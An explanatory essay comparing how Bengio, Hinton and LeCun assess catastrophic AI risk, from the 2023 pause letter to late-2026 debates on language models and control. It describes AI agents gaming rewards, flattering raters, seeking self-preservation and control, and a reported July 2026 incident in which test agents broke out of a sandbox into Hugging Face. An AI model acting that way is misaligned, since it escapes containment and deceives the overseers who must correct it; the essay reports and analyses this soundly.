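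## Bengio, Hinton and LeCun on catastrophic risk

Bengio, Hinton and LeCun shared the Turing Award, computer science's equivalent of a Nobel Prize, and their split made news because nobody could accuse either side of not understanding the technology. Hinton has since won the Nobel Prize in Physics, and Bengio is the most cited scientist alive, according to CBS News' *We're racing towards huge dangers* (2026). LeCun was still the only one of the three who wasn't deeply worried when Forlini interviewed him in October 2026 for *AI 'godfather' Yann LeCun has 'zero concerns' about human extinction*. But a prize for past research doesn't make someone a good forecaster, so their reasons matter more than their reputations.

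### Bengio's change of mind

In *Slowing down development of AI systems passing the Turing test*, a 2023 post on his website, Bengio explained why he had signed the pause letter. He said he probably wouldn't have signed such a letter a year earlier, but progress had sped up unexpectedly. He expected companies competing with ChatGPT to rush and to give up the openness of the previous decade. Laws take years to pass, so he wanted to slow development of the largest systems while governments caught up.

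He wrote at the time that it would be "technically wrong" to claim that GPT-4 would become autonomous and threaten humanity. He was more afraid of what malicious or careless people might do with such tools and their successors, though he added that nobody could rule out dangerous autonomous systems in the foreseeable future.

In the same post, Bengio said he disagreed with much of what longtermists had written. He argued that risks become more uncertain the further away they are, and that harm to people alive today is much more tangible. This is a problem for any account that traces the warnings to longtermism, because the Future of Life Institute consulted Bengio on the letter, and he based his warning on commercial pressure, slow legislation and the misuse of AI. He may have picked up some ideas from longtermist colleagues, but his argument doesn't depend on the interests of trillions of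 future people.

Bengio (2026) gave a more personal account in an open letter to AI researchers, published by the newsletter Transformer. He wrote that he had played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. ChatGPT showed him that the field was much further along than he had assumed. The two accounts agree on the timing, but the 2023 post is better evidence of his reasons because he wrote it within weeks of signing.

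His standard for acceptable risk has become stricter. In 2023 he wanted to weigh all risks by their size and probability. By October 2025 he was arguing that extinction, or even the destruction of democracy, would be so bad that a 1% chance of it was "not acceptable", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *AI godfather warns humanity risks extinction by hyperintelligent machines*. A 1% chance of killing 8 billion people means 80 million expected deaths, roughly the death toll of the Second World War. A year later he wrote that no level of risk of catastrophe was acceptable.

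The 1% version is easier to defend, because extinction is irreversible and most people exposed to the risk never agreed to it. A limit of zero would forbid almost everything, possibly including AI research that could prevent a pandemic.

Bengio now worries mainly about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks on their own. His *Why are AI agents lying, cheating and coordinating?* (2026) traces their misbehaviour to how developers train them. A model first learns to imitate human writing, which is full of people pursuing goals. Developers then use reinforcement learning, a form of trial and error that makes rewarded behaviour more likely. A more capable model is better at finding whatever earns the reward, including tricks its developers didn't want and can't see.

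Staying switched on and gaining control are useful for almost any goal. A model trained this way may therefore act to preserve itself even though nobody gave it that aim. Bengio says this doesn't require consciousness and that words such as "seek" are shorthand for a mechanism. He thinks the misbehaviour could become more severe as AI improves, unless developers change how they train the most advanced models.

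In 2025 Bengio founded LawZero, a non-profit in Montreal, to develop an alternative to AI agents. He proposes "non-agentic" AI, programs without goals of their own, according to BetaKit's *Yoshua Bengio warns of “catastrophic risks” of agentic AI*. Such programs could also check the systems that companies build. The Korea Times' *'We're losing control,' says AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio* (2026) puts LawZero's funding from Canada and Germany at CAN$300 million. But even if LawZero succeeds, companies might keep building agents, because customers pay for the work agents do.

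### Hinton's warnings

Hinton left his post as a vice president at Google in May 2023. He said he wanted to talk about the dangers of AI without considering the effect on Google, and that the company had acted responsibly. He had thought that machines more intelligent than people were 30 to 50 years away, or even further, but he no longer believed it.

Hinton's reasoning was partly technical. Many copies of the same model can learn from different data at once and share what they learn by exchanging their numerical settings, whereas people have to pass on knowledge slowly, through language. He concluded that machines could overtake people, and he knew of few cases in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. He signed the extinction statement four weeks after his departure became public.

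When asked why he worked on AI, Hinton used to quote the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, who said that when you see something "technically sweet" you go ahead and do it. He no longer says this and partly regrets his life's work, according to Alpañés (2026) in *Geoffrey Hinton, the godfather of AI*.

Hinton has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity in the coming decades at 10% to 20%. Jensen Huang, head of the chip maker Nvidia, said this figure was "not grounded on science" and that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong. Hinton replied that he was pointing to a serious risk and that nobody would board a bus with a 10% chance of crashing, as Constantin (2026) reports in *‘We’re creating alien beings’*. The comparison is a good reason for caution if the 10% is about right, but it doesn't show where the 10% comes from. The risk of a bus crash can be estimated from accident records,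 which don't exist for superintelligence.

About a week later, the headline of Alpañés' article quoted Hinton as putting the chance that AI "will destroy us" at 1%, without giving a period. Even 1% is too high by Bengio's standard. The figure had changed tenfold, but Hinton had told CNN that anyone who gives such probabilities is making a "wild guess", according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all*.

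Hinton's shorter-term prediction is easier to check. Booth (2026) reports in *AI ‘godfather’ Geoffrey Hinton* that in November 2026 Hinton warned of a large-scale incident that year or the next, such as a temporary blackout of financial or power systems. Kennedy (2026) reports in *‘Godfather’ of artificial intelligence warns an AI ‘Chernobyl’ is coming* that Hinton spoke of a coming AI "Chernobyl" later that month. If no such incident has happened by the end of 2027, Huang will have a better case.

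Hinton's proposed remedy is to build AI that cares about people. *AI Godfather Geoffrey Hinton Warns Humanity Is 'Toast'* (IBTimes UK, 2026) reports his warning that humanity is "toast" otherwise. Bengio's account of training suggests why this would be difficult. Human raters reward a model for answers they like, so it can learn to flatter them, and flattery may look much like care from the outside.

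### LeCun's case against language models

LeCun, who was Meta's chief AI scientist in 2023, rejected the warnings from the start. In Le Monde that April, he compared slowing AI research to obscurantism, and in June he called the fear of an AI takeover a projection of human nature onto machines. In his view, people want to dominate one another because of how they evolved, and a machine won't have that desire unless somebody builds it in. Bengio answers that a machine could seek control without that desire, because control would help it achieve other goals.

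In Digital Watch's *Steering the future of AI* (2025), the record of a public conversation that July, LeCun says that AI will match or surpass people in nearly all domains, possibly within a decade. But he doesn't believe that large language models will reach that level, because he thinks they lack lasting memory, real reasoning, the ability to plan and an understanding of the physical world.

One of his reasons is that a language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and uses the same amount of computation for each. A model that answers yes or no therefore uses as much computation on an easy question as on a hard one. People think about a hard question for longer, usually by imagining what might happen, without words.

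He also argues that language is much simpler than the world. Because the number of words is limited, a program can learn to predict which one is likely to come next, but it can't predict every detail of a video, such as the texture of a carpet that hasn't come into view. LeCun's alternative, the Joint Embedding Predictive Architecture (JEPA), turns the video into an abstract description and predicts how that description will change, leaving out unpredictable details. He has since left Meta and founded AMI Labs to develop this kind of AI, so he now has a commercial interest in being right about language models.

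LeCun's best-known comparison is between the data a large language model learns from and what a four-year-old child has seen. HEC Paris' *Are We All Wrong About AI?*, on a conference in February 2025, gives figures of about 2 million optic nerve fibres, each carrying about 1 byte per second. By the age of four, a child who is awake for 12 hours a day has been awake for about 63 million seconds and has taken in roughly 126 trillion bytes through sight. LeCun says this is at least as much as the largest language models get from all the public text on the internet.

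LeCun's comparison is a weak way to measure learning. Much of what a child sees is repetition, and people born blind still reach human-level intelligence. LeCun also counts touch and hearing, but the comparison shows only that children receive a lot of data, not that a machine needs the same kind.

At the VivaTech fair in Paris in 2026, LeCun told the journalist Steven Levy that there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models. French Tech Journal's *LLM-pilled* reports that he described people who believe otherwise as hypnotised, but granted that the models are superhuman at translation and some programming. He accused companies such as Anthropic of lobbying to make open-source AI illegal. He also accused them again of obscurantism, comparing them with the Catholic Church and the Ottoman Empire, which tried to resist the printing press.

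LeCun's comparison with printing depends on his view that language models spread knowledge and don't create it. The comparison fits a chatbot that answers questions about history better than an agent that can break into computers. LeCun expects AI assistants to supply most of people's information, and thinks that leaving them to a few companies in California or China would endanger democracy. Bengio, too, warned in 2023 about concentrated power. LeCun proposes open models that anyone can adapt, which would spread power more widely but also make dangerous abilities harder to take back.

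Arthur Mensch, head of the French AI company Mistral AI, made a similar complaint in February 2026, when he called talk of extreme risks a diversion. AlgorithmWatch says much the same, but Mistral sells AI models and might have to pay to comply with stricter safety rules. It can therefore profit from playing down the danger, just as American companies could profit from exaggerating it.

### Language models in late 2026

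LeCun's argument about computation is much weaker now. Models write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Each token still takes the same amount of computation, but models use many more tokens on hard problems. In 2026, AI systems solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades, work that requires long and careful reasoning.

LeCun has partly conceded this. *얀 르쿤 "AI 인류 지배는 공상과학"* ("Yann LeCun: AI ruling humanity is science fiction") (박, 2026) reports that he said in Seoul on 12 October 2026 that current AI only replays knowledge people have accumulated, except in mathematics and software development. The exception is large, but it fits what he said in July 2025, when he named mathematics, and perhaps programming, as special cases in which people do their thinking on paper. A system that learns from text would be strongest in such fields.

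LeCun's advice to other researchers looks worse. At the 2025 conference he told anyone interested in human-level AI not to work on language models, and said the field should abandon reinforcement learning. Developers used reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers to teach models the long reasoning that now works well in mathematics.

His argument is stronger about the physical world. Solving equations doesn't show that a program could cope with an unfamiliar kitchen, and he told the audience in Seoul that robots will need a new kind of AI to do things they haven't practised. But his claim about LLMs is hard to refute, because he said in 2025 that something would reach human-level intelligence and that by then "we will not be able to call them LLMs anymore". Today's models already learn from images and video and use software tools. If one of their successors matched people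 at everything, he could say that it was no longer a language model, but that wouldn't reassure people worried about losing control of it.

### Timing and control

In 2025 the three disagreed less about timing than their public quarrel suggests. LeCun thought it would take at least five years, and possibly ten or more, just to get on a good path to human-level AI, while Bengio expected major risks in five to ten years. Their views diverged in 2026. In July Bengio told UN News (2026) that AI was approaching or surpassing human abilities in many domains. In October Hinton said people had only a couple of years to adapt. LeCun said in Seoul that AI improves gradually and in many fields at once, so no superhuman system could suddenly appear and take over.

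They also disagree about what happened in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a security test. LeCun told Forlini that the agents were "doing exactly what they've been asked to do", and blamed badly designed sandboxes, the closed environments meant to contain them. Bengio counts the attack among cases of agents coordinating towards goals that nobody had specified. METR, an independent evaluation group, found in August that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test was scored. This fits part of each account, since the agents were trying to do well on the test but nobody had asked them to attack another company.

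The two explanations lead to some of the same measures. Constantin reports that in October Hinton and Bengio joined about 400 scientists in calling for a global organisation to write rules for containing AI models with hacking abilities and record failures. Better containment would also fix the leaky sandboxes LeCun blames. Bengio would still want developers to change the training, because a more capable agent might find a way out of a better sandbox.

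LeCun and Bengio both think that developers can build control into AI, and both talk of systems that are "safe by design". LeCun would give a system an objective and guardrails that limit what it can do, while Bengio would remove the system's own goals. LeCun expects machines with the intelligence of a rat or a cat to come first, which would give engineers time to learn. He compares the danger to the tiny chance that the next jetliner you board will blow up. Nicholas Thompson of The Atlantic, who was interviewing him, objected that aviation is one of the most regulated industries. LeCun replied that medical and driving systems already need official approval, and that chatbots don't because their risk of causing major harm is small.

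LeCun admitted that designing the right objectives and guardrails was "not a solved problem". He said his design would be very different from current language models, which have no real objectives beyond what a user types. His guarantee therefore doesn't cover the systems that companies sell today. For those he relies on fine-tuning, which is extra training to prevent dangerous answers, and on his belief that they aren't intelligent enough to take control. If he is wrong about how capable language models can become, most of his reassurance no longer holds.
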